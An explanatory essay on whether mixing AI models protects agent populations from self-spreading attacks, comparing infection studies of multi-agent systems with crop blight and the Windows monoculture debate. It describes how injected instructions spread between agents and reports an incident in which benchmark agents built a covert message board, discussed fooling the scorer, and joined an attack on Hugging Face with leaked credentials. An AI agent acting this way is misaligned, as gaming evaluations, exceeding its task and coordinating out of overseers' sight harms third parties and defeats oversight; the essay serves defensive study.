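# Model Monoculture and Deliberate Diversity as Protection for Populations of AI Agents

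## What is a model monoculture, and how could an attack spread through one?

A model monoculture is a group of AI agents that exchange messages and all run on the same trained model. The term comes from farming, where it means a field or region planted with a single variety, so a disease that can kill one plant can kill them all. Agents in a group divide up work. One reads incoming documents, another queries a database, another writes code, and each works from what the others send it. An attacker could write a message that takes over one agent and makes it forward the message to the others. Because they run on the same model, they probably have the same weakness, so the message could take them over too.

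Running several different models might stop the message partway, much as farmers hope a mixed planting will slow a blight. Its success would depend mostly on how often an attack that works against one model also works against another. Whether the protection would be worthwhile depends on how much expense, testing and unevenness in the quality of work the extra models would add.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and the ability to send and receive messages. Its base model is the set of trained weights it runs on, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A version that has been fine-tuned, or trained a little further for a narrower job, still has the same base model. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and message channels. A provider is a company that develops a model or sells access to it. A population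 is a set of communicating agents, and it is uniform if all of them run on one base model or mixed if they run on two or more. Deliberate diversity means choosing a mixed population to limit how much one attack or fault can affect. An infectious attack is content that makes an agent misbehave and pass the content on. An agent's susceptibility is the probability that it adopts such content when exposed to it.

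### The layers at which agents can be alike

Calling a population uniform tells us only that its agents share the same weights, but agents can resemble each other in other ways too. Two agents with identical weights will tend to respond to the same text in the same way, apart from randomness in how models pick their words and differences in the rest of their context. Models can also belong to the same family, meaning that a provider trained them in succession on similar data, or that they were trained on one another's output. Their weights differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on another, but they may well share blind spots.

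Providers can also screen what reaches their models. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, ran into this when they tried to give several models the same unfinished record of work. Some providers' gateways rejected the record in its original form, so the team rewrote part of it as plain text. Filtering on another route reduced the usable pairs of runs from 20 to 18. Two agents on different models from one provider may share the same filter, in which case a gap in that filter exposes both.

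Agents on different models can still share a harness, a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation) and a tool protocol (the agreed format in which agents call tools and hand over results). Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments of agent benchmarks across 15 public code repositories and tested some of the paths between runs that were supposed to be separate. In mini-SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, they started two environments with the default settings and were able to pass three freshly made markers from one to the other, because both environments had joined the same network. Harbor, another harness, gave each session its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed there. These tests involved no model, so the path in mini-SWE-agent would have been open even between agents running on different models.

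### One infection, step by step

Wu and colleagues use terms from epidemiology. A session, meaning one agent at work on one task, starts susceptible. It becomes exposed when it receives harmful content, infected when it acts on that content or writes a harmful continuation of it, and recovered when it returns to safe behaviour or somebody isolates or resets it. The infection is in the context, the text the model is working from, and the weights never change, so the same model can be infected in one session and healthy in another at the same time.

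Suppose a firm runs five agents in sequence, as in the experiments in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024). They are a reader, a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, and the reader opens the firm's e-mail. An outsider sends an e-mail with instructions hidden in it. The reader is exposed when it opens the e-mail, and nothing has gone wrong yet. But a language model receives the e-mail and its owner's orders as one stream of text, so it may follow the outsider's instructions instead of its owner's.

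If it does, that is adoption. Wu and colleagues tried to measure how likely this is when the harmful content looks like work already under way. They wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action, such as an improper software release. The agent received an ordinary task, a direct malicious request, or the record of a predecessor that had been about to take the prohibited action, in which case it was told only to continue. Across four model routes (a route is a model reached through a particular service), the agents did harm in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks and 40 to 95% of inherited ones. The rate for inherited tasks was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than for direct malicious requests. Each route had only one run per scenario in each condition, so a five-point difference is a single scenario, and the harmful records came from a model that the researchers chose for its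 weakened refusals. The gap between ordinary and inherited tasks is still too large for these limitations to explain, which suggests that agents that almost never start harmful work may readily continue it.

The infected reader then keeps the content in its context, in a long-term memory that it searches later, or in a file. Where the content is stored determines how long the agent can pass it on. The reader spreads the content by copying it into its summary for the strategist, or by leaving it in a shared folder or a service that others read. The spread also depends on how much of the message history the other agents see. When Lee and Tiwari let every agent read the whole history, one agent's resistance did not protect the agents after it. When agents saw only part of the history from their predecessors, a single resistant agent stopped the attack from spreading further, and the attack's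 success rate was about 20% lower.

The last stage is recovery or reset, in which the agent corrects itself or an operator clears its memory. Neither makes the agent immune, and if the content is still in the shared folder, the agent will encounter it again. An outbreak can grow when an infected agent infects, on average, more than one other agent before it recovers. This average is called the reproduction number, R.

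### The first demonstrations

*Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that all ran on one image-reading model and chatted in pairs. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar set-up. In each round, the agents pair off at random, one asking and one answering. The questioner searches its own album for a picture that suits the conversation and sends it with a question, and the answerer adds the picture to its album. The attacker has access to only one agent, and plants in its album a picture altered so that the search will keep choosing it. The agents then pass the picture on to each other without further action by the attacker.

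Ma and colleagues write the spread as an equation. Let *p* be the share of agents infected in round *t*, α the chance that a healthy agent catches the infection from an infected partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

p(t+1) = p(t) + ½ · α · p(t) · (1 − p(t)) − γ · p(t).

The factor of one half appears because pictures travel only from questioner to answerer. A small infection grows if α is more than twice γ, and it levels off when a share 1 − 2γ/α of the agents is infected. With α close to 1 and no recovery, the number of infected agents grows by half in each early round. At that pace one infected agent becomes a thousand in about 17 rounds and a million in about 34, so a larger population delays the spread very little.

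In Ma and colleagues' own experiments, the attack reached a cumulative infection rate above 95% without a defence, and their defence kept the rate below 5.47%. Each agent simulates its upcoming conversations under several personalities and treats suspiciously similar results as a sign of infection. It then rolls back its album or looks for the picture responsible. Earlier defences instead released a more contagious "cure" picture. Ma and colleagues object that this makes the population more uniform, because every cured agent retrieves the same picture and gives similar answers.

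In the equation, a uniform population has a single α that applies to every pair. Ma and colleagues attribute the spread in *Agent Smith* to the agents' shared visual encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers a model can use. This explanation supports the worry about monoculture, but it also suggests that using different language models may not protect a population. Two models with different names and weights would still share the part that the picture exploits if they were built around the same encoder.

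Lee and Tiwari tested the idea with plain text instead of images. They paired 120 user instructions with poisoned e-mails, PDFs and web pages and ran the five-agent line on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Text that copied itself from agent to agent did better than text that did not in most of the scam, malware and manipulation tests, by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5 when agents shared their full history. Stealing data was harder because several agents had to cooperate, and the non-copying attack did better at it by some 8% on average once more than three agents were involved. Where agents saw only partial histories, the non-copying attack could rarely get past two of them. When attacks failed, GPT-4o more often ignored the planted text, while GPT-3.5 more often garbled it or did nothing useful with it.

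Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, with one citizen infected at the start. Agents met in random pairs and held four exchanges per turn. On average, the whole town was infected by turn 4.7 with ten agents and by turn 6.3 with twenty. If the paper's percentages for larger towns also express turns as a share of population, fifty agents took about 10.7 turns. As in an epidemic, the infection followed a logistic curve, spreading quickly at first and slowing as healthy agents ran out.

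That result depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, which it picked by recency, relevance and an importance score that the model assigned. The infection took over the town when the planted text also raised its own importance score. Without that, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. All the agents had the same base model in both cases, so sharing a model was not enough to cause an outbreak.

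### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved real systems, though nobody had set out to infect anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

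Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. Its designers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages there by creating directories whose names the others could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer.

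The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of that project. Agents were looking there for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract files from the company's servers, another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds stopped their work to join. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

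Much of this matches the infection cycle. Agents found a harmful plan on a shared board, adopted it, improved it and posted it again for later agents. The board also outlasted the agents' memories. Resets of their software environments wiped recent work, and one agent later found messages of its own that it had no record of sending. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

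METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, which it calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model. Wu and colleagues relay OpenAI's description, which also attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies on difficult tasks. The population was therefore only barely mixed. Both models came from the same provider and worked on the same benchmark, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally screen Sol's hacking requests for the test.

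One detail in METR's account suggests that the similarity of the agents' models contributed to the episode. Agents seemed to understand at once messages too terse for an outsider to follow, and METR suggests that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks may have shared context without stating it. But the agents also had much in common besides their weights. They faced the same scorer, held the same mistaken belief about how it checked their work, and many had the same kind of impossible task. When METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, though METR did not have time to check these labels closely. Engineers call it correlated failure when several systems fail on the same input more often than independent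 systems would. Correlated failure can fill a message board with misbehaving agents even if none of them infected another.

Nobody repeated the experiment with a different mixture of models, and METR gives no rate of joining for each model. As a rough comparison, a search for the message board turned up 1,196 transcripts, of which 122, about a tenth, came from Sol, while Sol made up a twentieth of the attackers. Sol agents may therefore have joined less often, but they may also have started at different times, had smaller budgets or stopped earlier, and METR may have counted the two shares differently. Some Sol agents did join, so having a second model in the population did not fully contain the attack. Nobody knows what a population split evenly between models from rival companies would have done.

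METR's investigation also had a monoculture problem. There were over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and could not rule out having been misled by them.

### The case for diversity and the case against it

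Every outbreak depends on the chance that the next agent also gives way, and the argument for deliberate diversity is that it lowers this chance. If an attacker has tuned a message or a picture to one set of weights, an agent with different weights may be unaffected. Diversity can stop an outbreak without making any agent immune. In Ma and colleagues' equation, if agents recover with probability 0.1 per round, an attack that passes between partners with probability 0.3 will grow, but halving that probability to 0.15 makes it die out. Diversity may also help with failures that involve no attacker. Agents on different models might be slower to join each other's schemes or adopt each other's shorthand, and an auditor on a different model is less likely to see things the way the audited agent does. None of the demonstrations above contradicts the argument for diversity.

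Mixing models may offer limited protection, because much of what spread in these cases was ordinary language, which every model reads. Both models in Lee and Tiwari's experiments could be infected, all four routes that Wu and colleagues tested did harm in at least 40% of the inherited tasks, and both of OpenAI's models joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each extra model also gives an attacker another way in. An attacker who wants a foothold needs only the weakest model, and an operator who picks a less capable one for variety may be adding that weak point. Mixing models does nothing about a shared folder, network or harness, but other measures can help whatever model is running. Wu and colleagues closed the leak between sessions by turning off networking for the receiving environment, and Ma and colleagues cleaned infected albums without changing any model weights. An operator with limited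 time may do better to close those paths before considering a second model.

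## When does crop diversity stop disease?

Plant scientists have been testing mixtures of crop varieties for more than forty years. Some mixtures have almost eliminated a disease, and others have done nothing. The outcome depends mainly on how many kinds of plant the parasite can infect and how it travels between them. (Biologists who study this question count disease-causing fungi, bacteria and viruses as parasites, along with worms and lice.)

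Rice blast is a fungal disease. A diseased patch on a leaf releases spores that drift to other leaves, where some start new patches. Plants of one modern variety are nearly identical genetically, so a strain that can infect one of them can infect almost any plant its spores reach. Suppose a farmer replaces half of the plants with a variety that this strain cannot infect. About half of the spores that travel to another plant then die there. Fewer patches form and release spores, and the reduction compounds over the season. Plants of the susceptible variety benefit too, because fewer spores reach them.

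### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers plant hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing two parent lines. To keep the mother plants from pollinating themselves, workers used to pull off their tassels, which make the pollen, by hand. From the early 1960s companies saved this labour by using mother plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it carries a few genes that a plant inherits from its mother. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 had the Texas type.

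Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known the Texas type was also susceptible to southern corn leaf blight. This fungal disease had done little damage in the United States before a new strain, race T, arrived. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that scientists found race T in the Philippines in 1961 and that it first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. It spread through the southeastern states between February and June 1970, and winds then carried its spores north. By late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

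The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of roughly 15%. Drought caused some of the shortfall, so Bauer treats the figure as a combined estimate for blight and drought. Bruns puts the cost at $1 billion at the time, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts it at about $8 billion in current terms.

A simple experiment had already pointed to the cause. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), researchers there noticed that Texas plants were badly diseased while the male plants beside them were almost healthy. They then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the Texas type was susceptible. The disease was yellow leaf blight, which a different fungus causes. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an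 Evolutionary Mystery*, note that this second fungus had the same specificity as race T and emerged at about the same time. Each makes a toxin that harms only certain hosts, so one shared weakness exposed the crop to two separate parasites. The genes for race T's toxin also occur in ancestral species, which suggests that they are much older than Texas corn.

The corn of 1970 was uniform in a single component. Hybrids that differed in every other gene would still have shared it, just as different language models can share an image encoder. But uniformity alone was not enough to cause an epidemic. Companies had sold Texas corn for years without a disaster, and Bauer argues that the epidemic also needed a virulent strain and warm, damp weather. Farmers still planted a good deal of Texas seed in 1971, when yields set a record, which he attributes mostly to cool, dry weather in July and August.

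According to the American Phytopathological Society, plant pathologists had identified the cause and a likely solution by late summer 1970, and the solution was in place after one cycle of seed production. The industry went back to normal cytoplasm, which removed the shared weakness without having to plant a mixture. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* argues that the one-year epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology, not a blunder by breeders. This is a fair objection to treating the epidemic as a simple lesson against monoculture, but the quick recovery depended on having resistant seed to go back to.

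Mixing Texas corn with normal corn seems to have helped only modestly. In *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, Sumner and Littrell planted blends of the two in Georgia and infected some of the Texas plants. Yield loss was directly proportional to the percentage of Texas plants, and it also varied with distance from the infected plants. Loss would be proportional even if the resistant plants gave their neighbours no protection, because fewer plants would be vulnerable. If the resistant plants had also protected their neighbours, loss should have fallen faster than the share of Texas plants.

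### The rice trial in Yunnan

A trial in Yunnan, in southwestern China, had a far better result. In large-scale field experiments, Zhu Youyong and colleagues planted glutinous (sticky) rice, a valuable crop that is susceptible to blast, among hybrid rice that resists it. Blast was 94% less severe and the glutinous variety yielded 89% more. The team published the results in *Nature* in August 2000, and Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the trial, summarises them.

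Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay* (2007), an account of a visit to the fields with Zhu, describes the layout. Strips of the tall local rice stand between wide bands of the hybrid, which stop the disease from jumping from one strip to the next. The shorter hybrid also keeps the tall plants from falling over, so some of the gain in yield may have nothing to do with disease.

The wide bands are important. *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues) compared different ratios of a hybrid, Shanyou 63, to a glutinous variety, Huangkenuo. Protection improved as the share of hybrid rice rose, and it was complete against blast on the neck of the grain head at 12.4 hybrid plants to each glutinous one. The paper recommends ratios between 12.4 and 18.9 to one, at which glutinous rice makes up only 5 to 7% of the plants. If the proportions in Zhu's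 trial were anything like these, the 89% gain applied to a small part of the harvest. The mixed fields in Fang's study did yield more overall than the two varieties would have if grown separately on the same land. Across many crops, though, *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) reports that mixtures yield only about 2 to 4% more than single varieties on average.

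*Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (*Metabolites*, 2024) reports a later trial of the same two varieties, which found a smaller but still large effect. Interplanting cut the index of blast severity in Huangkenuo by 69%, from 6.36 to 1.97, while the change in the hybrid was not statistically significant. So the susceptible plants did better when surrounded by resistant plants, which the Georgia corn blends had not clearly shown. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* proposes a further reason for the success in Yunnan. The two kinds of rice belong to different subspecies, and each may have had its own blast strains that did poorly on the other. Each kind would then have acted as a barrier to the other's strains.

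### What the pooled studies show

The Yunnan mixture was well designed, so its results may not be typical. Researchers estimate the typical effect of mixtures with meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They often express the result as an effect size *g*, the difference in parasitism between diverse and uniform populations, measured in standard deviations. A negative *g* means the diverse populations had less disease.

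Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, combined 67 effect sizes from 23 studies of hosts other than crops. Gibson and Nguyen convert the overall result to *g* = −0.353, a moderate benefit. Diversity protected hosts against microparasites, which include bacteria and most fungi, but not against larger parasites.

Gibson and Nguyen's own analysis covers 102 studies, some of them on crops. In crop experiments, mixtures had about half as much disease as single varieties. In experiments on animals and other hosts outside farming, diversity reduced parasitism by about 20%. Crops may benefit more because breeders often rely on single genes with strong effects for resistance, and know which varieties resist which diseases, so they can choose plants that complement each other. The benefit varied a lot even among crops.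 Across 11 studies of wheat stem rust, mixtures had 28% less rust on average, but some had more than the single varieties.

Gibson and Nguyen found no overall relationship between diversity and parasitism in surveys of wild populations (the average correlation was −0.029). They suggest this could be because causation runs in both directions. Diversity may reduce disease, but heavy parasitism can also make a population more diverse, because a parasite that attacks the most common type gives rarer types an advantage. Finding many parasites in a diverse population therefore doesn't show that diversity failed to protect it.

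Ekroth and colleagues found that protection did not depend on whether the parasite infects one species or several. But Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, combined the animal and bacterial data from both meta-analyses (211 effect sizes) and found significant protection only against parasites of a single host species. The effect was −0.54 standard deviations when those parasites were genetically uniform and −0.76 when they were diverse. For parasites with several host species, the estimates were −0.42 and −0.23, and neither was statistically significant. Both are still negative, which is better evidence for weak protection against these parasites than for none. Paplauskas also uses the number of host species as a stand-in for how precisely a parasite matches particular genetic types within a species, which few studies have measured.

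His model also shows why a uniform population is a gamble. If one parasite strain is circulating, the population may happen to resist it completely, in which case diversifying could only make things worse. If many strains are circulating, one will probably match the population's type and infect it. His data support the claim about average disease better than the claim about variation in outbreak size, because across all the studies diversity had no detectable effect on that variation.

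### How mixtures fail

A parasite that infects every variety can spread through a field however the farmer mixes them. According to *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement*, race O of the fungus behind the corn blight infects all types of maize, while race T is especially virulent on Texas plants. Replacing Texas corn with normal corn therefore worked against race T but would have made little difference to race O. Varieties chosen to stop one disease can do worse against another. *Mix and manage*, a study of wheat mixtures, found less wheat blast on average in mixtures than in single varieties, but symptoms of a second leaf disease tended to increase.

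Parasites also evolve. Many resistance genes work by recognising a particular feature of the parasite, and a strain that loses the feature can infect the plant. In a mixture, a strain that gets past two such genes can infect twice as many plants as a strain that gets past one, so mixtures favour strains that overcome several resistances at once. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how breeders in Niigata Prefecture, Japan, converted the popular variety Koshihikari into a set of lines with different resistance to blast but the same eating quality. Farmers planted the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Because the blast fungus could evolve, scientists monitored which virulent strains were present, and the prefecture changed the proportions of the lines in the seed in response.

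Planting at the wrong scale can also cancel the benefit. *Mix and manage* explains that spore density falls exponentially with distance from the source, so if each variety occupies a large block, most spores will land on the variety they came from. Planting varieties very close together doesn't help with spores that never leave the plant. Bauer, for example, describes rain splashing blight from a corn plant's lower leaves to its upper ones. A small mixed plot also can't stop spores blowing in from a whole region of susceptible fields. In the eight crop studies that Gibson and Nguyen could analyse in most detail, mixtures gave strong protection when researchers infected plants directly, but only a marginal benefit when plants caught the disease from their surroundings. This difference disappeared in the larger set of 55 studies, so it is only a hint that protection depends on where the infection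 starts.

Mixed crops can also be awkward to harvest and sell. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, noted that the Chinese farmers could easily separate the two kinds of rice because they harvested by hand. Some wheat farmers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States mix varieties that they can harvest and sell together. The lines of Koshihikari avoid the problem because they are alike in everything the buyer cares about. Even where a mixture works, farmers have to learn to grow it. *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China* (2009), a doctoral thesis, credits the mixture's spread in Yunnan to close ties among researchers, advisers, officials and farmers.

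### Three conditions for a mixture to work

The cases above suggest that mixing limits an outbreak when three conditions hold. Researchers can test each condition in any population where something harmful spreads by contact.

**The parasite is specialised.** One test is to expose hosts of two types to the same dose of a parasite that is spreading among hosts of the first type. Mixing the types can help if the parasite infects the second type much less often, but it can't reduce the parasite's spread if both are infected equally often. The test needs repeating with parasites from each type and with several strains, because races T and O would give opposite results. The same kind of experiment could show whether attacks on AI models are specialised in this sense.

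**Enough contacts are between hosts of different types.** This depends on the layout as well as the number of each type. If a field is half one variety and half another, but each is planted in a solid block, few spores cross between them. Researchers can test this by tracing where the parasite goes from each infected host and recording how often it reaches a host of a different type. They should also compare the susceptible type in the mixture with the same type grown alone, since a lower disease total could mean only that there were fewer susceptible hosts.

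**The parasite does not quickly become a generalist.** To check this, researchers have to let the parasite spread through the mixture for many generations, then repeat the exposure test and look for strains that now infect both types. "Quickly" is relative to how long it takes to change the mixture. The seed industry needed one production cycle to replace Texas corn, and Niigata could adjust its seed only because people were watching for new strains.

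## What did the software monoculture debate settle?

Security experts applied the farming argument to software almost unchanged in 2003, when more than nine in ten personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. Software differs from crops in ways that shaped the dispute. Somebody has to configure each computer and fix its flaws, computers have to communicate with one another, and an attacker can study a product before choosing how to break it. The same is true of language models, so the software debate is a closer precedent for them than rice or corn.

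### The 2003 report

The dispute began with a report published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned of Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case. In that report, *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the near-universal use of Windows put whole societies at risk. They thought an attack could do harm on that scale in two ways. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, but a government knows where those are and can spend heavily on guarding them. Or it could set off a cascade, in which each captured computer attacks others. Most of the computers in a cascade belong to ordinary users, who rarely know how to defend them.

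A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it spreads most easily when the computers are alike. Nearly all computers had the same flaws, so a worm such as Slammer could use one method everywhere. An identical spare computer helps when the original breaks down at random, but an attack that reaches the original will also reach the spare. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a variety of systems could limit a cascade.

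They also thought that Windows was unusually weak. By the estimates they used, Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing systems. If complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, Windows should have had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Users could not easily switch, because Microsoft tied its applications closely to Windows and did not document the interfaces that rivals needed. Anyone who exchanged documents with users of Microsoft Office ended up needing Office too.

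Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to step in. They proposed that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and that people harmed by security flaws have an effective right to sue. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications of its main interfaces, and either to release Office for Linux and the Mac with matching features or to document its protocols well enough for others to build replacements. Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would have created two monopolies and left users' software as uniform as before.

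Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek (2006). Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the Windows monoculture was a global security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory".

### What the critics said

Critics of the monoculture argument began with the benefits of uniformity. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter to a medical journal in which two biologists observed that a single dominant operating system makes it easier to share both data and viruses. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, a printed exchange of views, Dave Aucsmith argued that a firm that mixed systems would pay more to buy, run and maintain its computers, and would have to redevelop its custom applications for each system. He pointed out that airlines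 standardise their fleets to save money, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

The critics also thought that a single product was easier to defend. A firm that uses one product can hire people who know it well, lock down its settings and apply each repair everywhere. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that a firm with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. Slammer seems to support this, because it infected computers whose owners had not installed a patch that had been available for six months, and a second operating system would have given them more patches to keep up with. Geer and colleagues partly answered this argument by noting that Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days in 2003, that patches often introduced new flaws, and that operators of critical systems were reluctant to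 change anything that worked.

Others doubted that enough different operating systems were available. Bradner (2004) called the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant". He reasoned that if an organisation ran operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, one flaw would put about 10% of it at risk, but he could not see how anyone would find more than three.

Diversity makes a complete takeover harder without ruling it out. The critics could add that attackers can write for several platforms. Geer and colleagues had themselves noticed that skilled attackers packed several exploits (methods of using a flaw) into one worm, and such a worm could include one for each operating system. But the attackers would first have to find a flaw in each. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* that if the owner installs every patch,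 those flaws must be undisclosed, and a vendor may repair the first before the attacker finds the last.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven people who signed the 2003 report, later accepted several of these points. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monoculture was dangerous, but no longer thought computers were as uniform as potatoes. Machines with the same operating system have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He estimated that Storm, a later and particularly virulent worm, had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the report had played down the cost of diversity. He wrote that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff.

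His last objection was that a firm might manage only two operating systems, whereas South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, and that "two is little better than one". He added that two systems can be worse than one, because an attacker can get into the network through whichever is weaker.

### When uniformity helps

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to require nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that considered the plan, with 18 speakers from industry and universities. (Fred Schneider of Cornell University is not the Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report.) Schneider and his colleague Ken Birman wrote up the findings and sorted attacks into three classes.

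- **Configuration attacks** exploit the way somebody has set up a computer, such as a service left open by mistake.
- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the design or code of the software itself.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the assumption that another machine is safe to deal with.

Uniformity helps against configuration attacks. Secure settings are hard to get right, so having experts work out one set carefully and copy it everywhere is better than setting up every machine differently, when at least one will probably be set up badly. A monoculture makes technology attacks worse, for the reasons Geer and colleagues gave. Trust attacks are easier when the machines differ. Computers in one part of a network usually trust each other more than outsiders, so an attacker who captures any of them can use it to reach the rest, and a varied group gives the attacker more kinds of weakness to choose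 from.

How well diversity protects a firm depends on whether its machines trust one another. Suppose that in any year an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in operating system A, and an independent 10% chance of finding one in B. A firm that runs only A has a 10% chance of losing every machine. A firm that runs half of each has a 1% chance of losing every machine and an 18% chance of losing half, so both firms lose a tenth of their machines in an average year. If any captured machine can be used to take over the others, the uniform firm's chance of losing everything is still 10%, but the mixed firm's rises to 19%. So Schneier's worry about the weakest system is justified mainly where machines trust one another. That includes agents that act on each other's messages, unless their operator limits what those messages can make them do.

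The workshop recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture, because the participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common. They had no data to confirm this and suggested that the National Security Agency might have some. They also expected that once the Air Force had closed off the easy configuration attacks, attackers would turn to flaws in the software that all its machines shared. Birman and Schneider presented the argument to a wider audience in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that calling monocultures exceptionally vulnerable is an oversimplification, and that a monoculture is a sensible defence if its owner combines it with automated diversity, which makes copies of the same program differ internally.

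### How many flaws do operating systems share?

Most people in this debate had no measurements of how much protection a second operating system gives. Garcia and colleagues produced some from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of security flaws. They took the entries from 1994 to 2011 for 11 server operating systems, removed doubtful entries, and counted how many of the remaining 2,270 flaws affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

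The table gives some of their counts. The last column excludes flaws in bundled applications and those that an attacker can use only from the machine itself, so it comes closest to counting the flaws a worm could exploit on a bare server.

| Pair | Flaws in each system | Shared flaws | Shared flaws usable over a network, without applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
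| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD Unix) | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| FreeBSD and Windows 2000 | 279 and 495 | 4 | 4 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

Shared code explains most of the pattern. About 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003, because Microsoft reused much of its code. Fewer than one in 200 of Red Hat's flaws were also in Windows 2003. More than half of the 55 pairs shared at most one flaw of the kind in the last column. The few flaws that affected many systems tended to be in network protocols that every computer has to use. The most widespread in this count affected six systems and was in TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. It let an attacker put a machine out of service but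 not take it over.

In an earlier version of the study, *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues tested whether past overlap could guide the choice of operating systems. They imagined a service that runs on four machines and works correctly as long as no more than one is compromised. Using only data up to 2005, they chose the best single system, Debian, and the best mixture, Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers reported nine flaws that would have let an attacker into all four Debian machines. Only one flaw affected more than one machine in the mixture, and it affected two.

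These results suggest that Schneier was too pessimistic about having only a few alternatives. A handful of systems can be enough if they are unrelated and the service can survive the loss of one.

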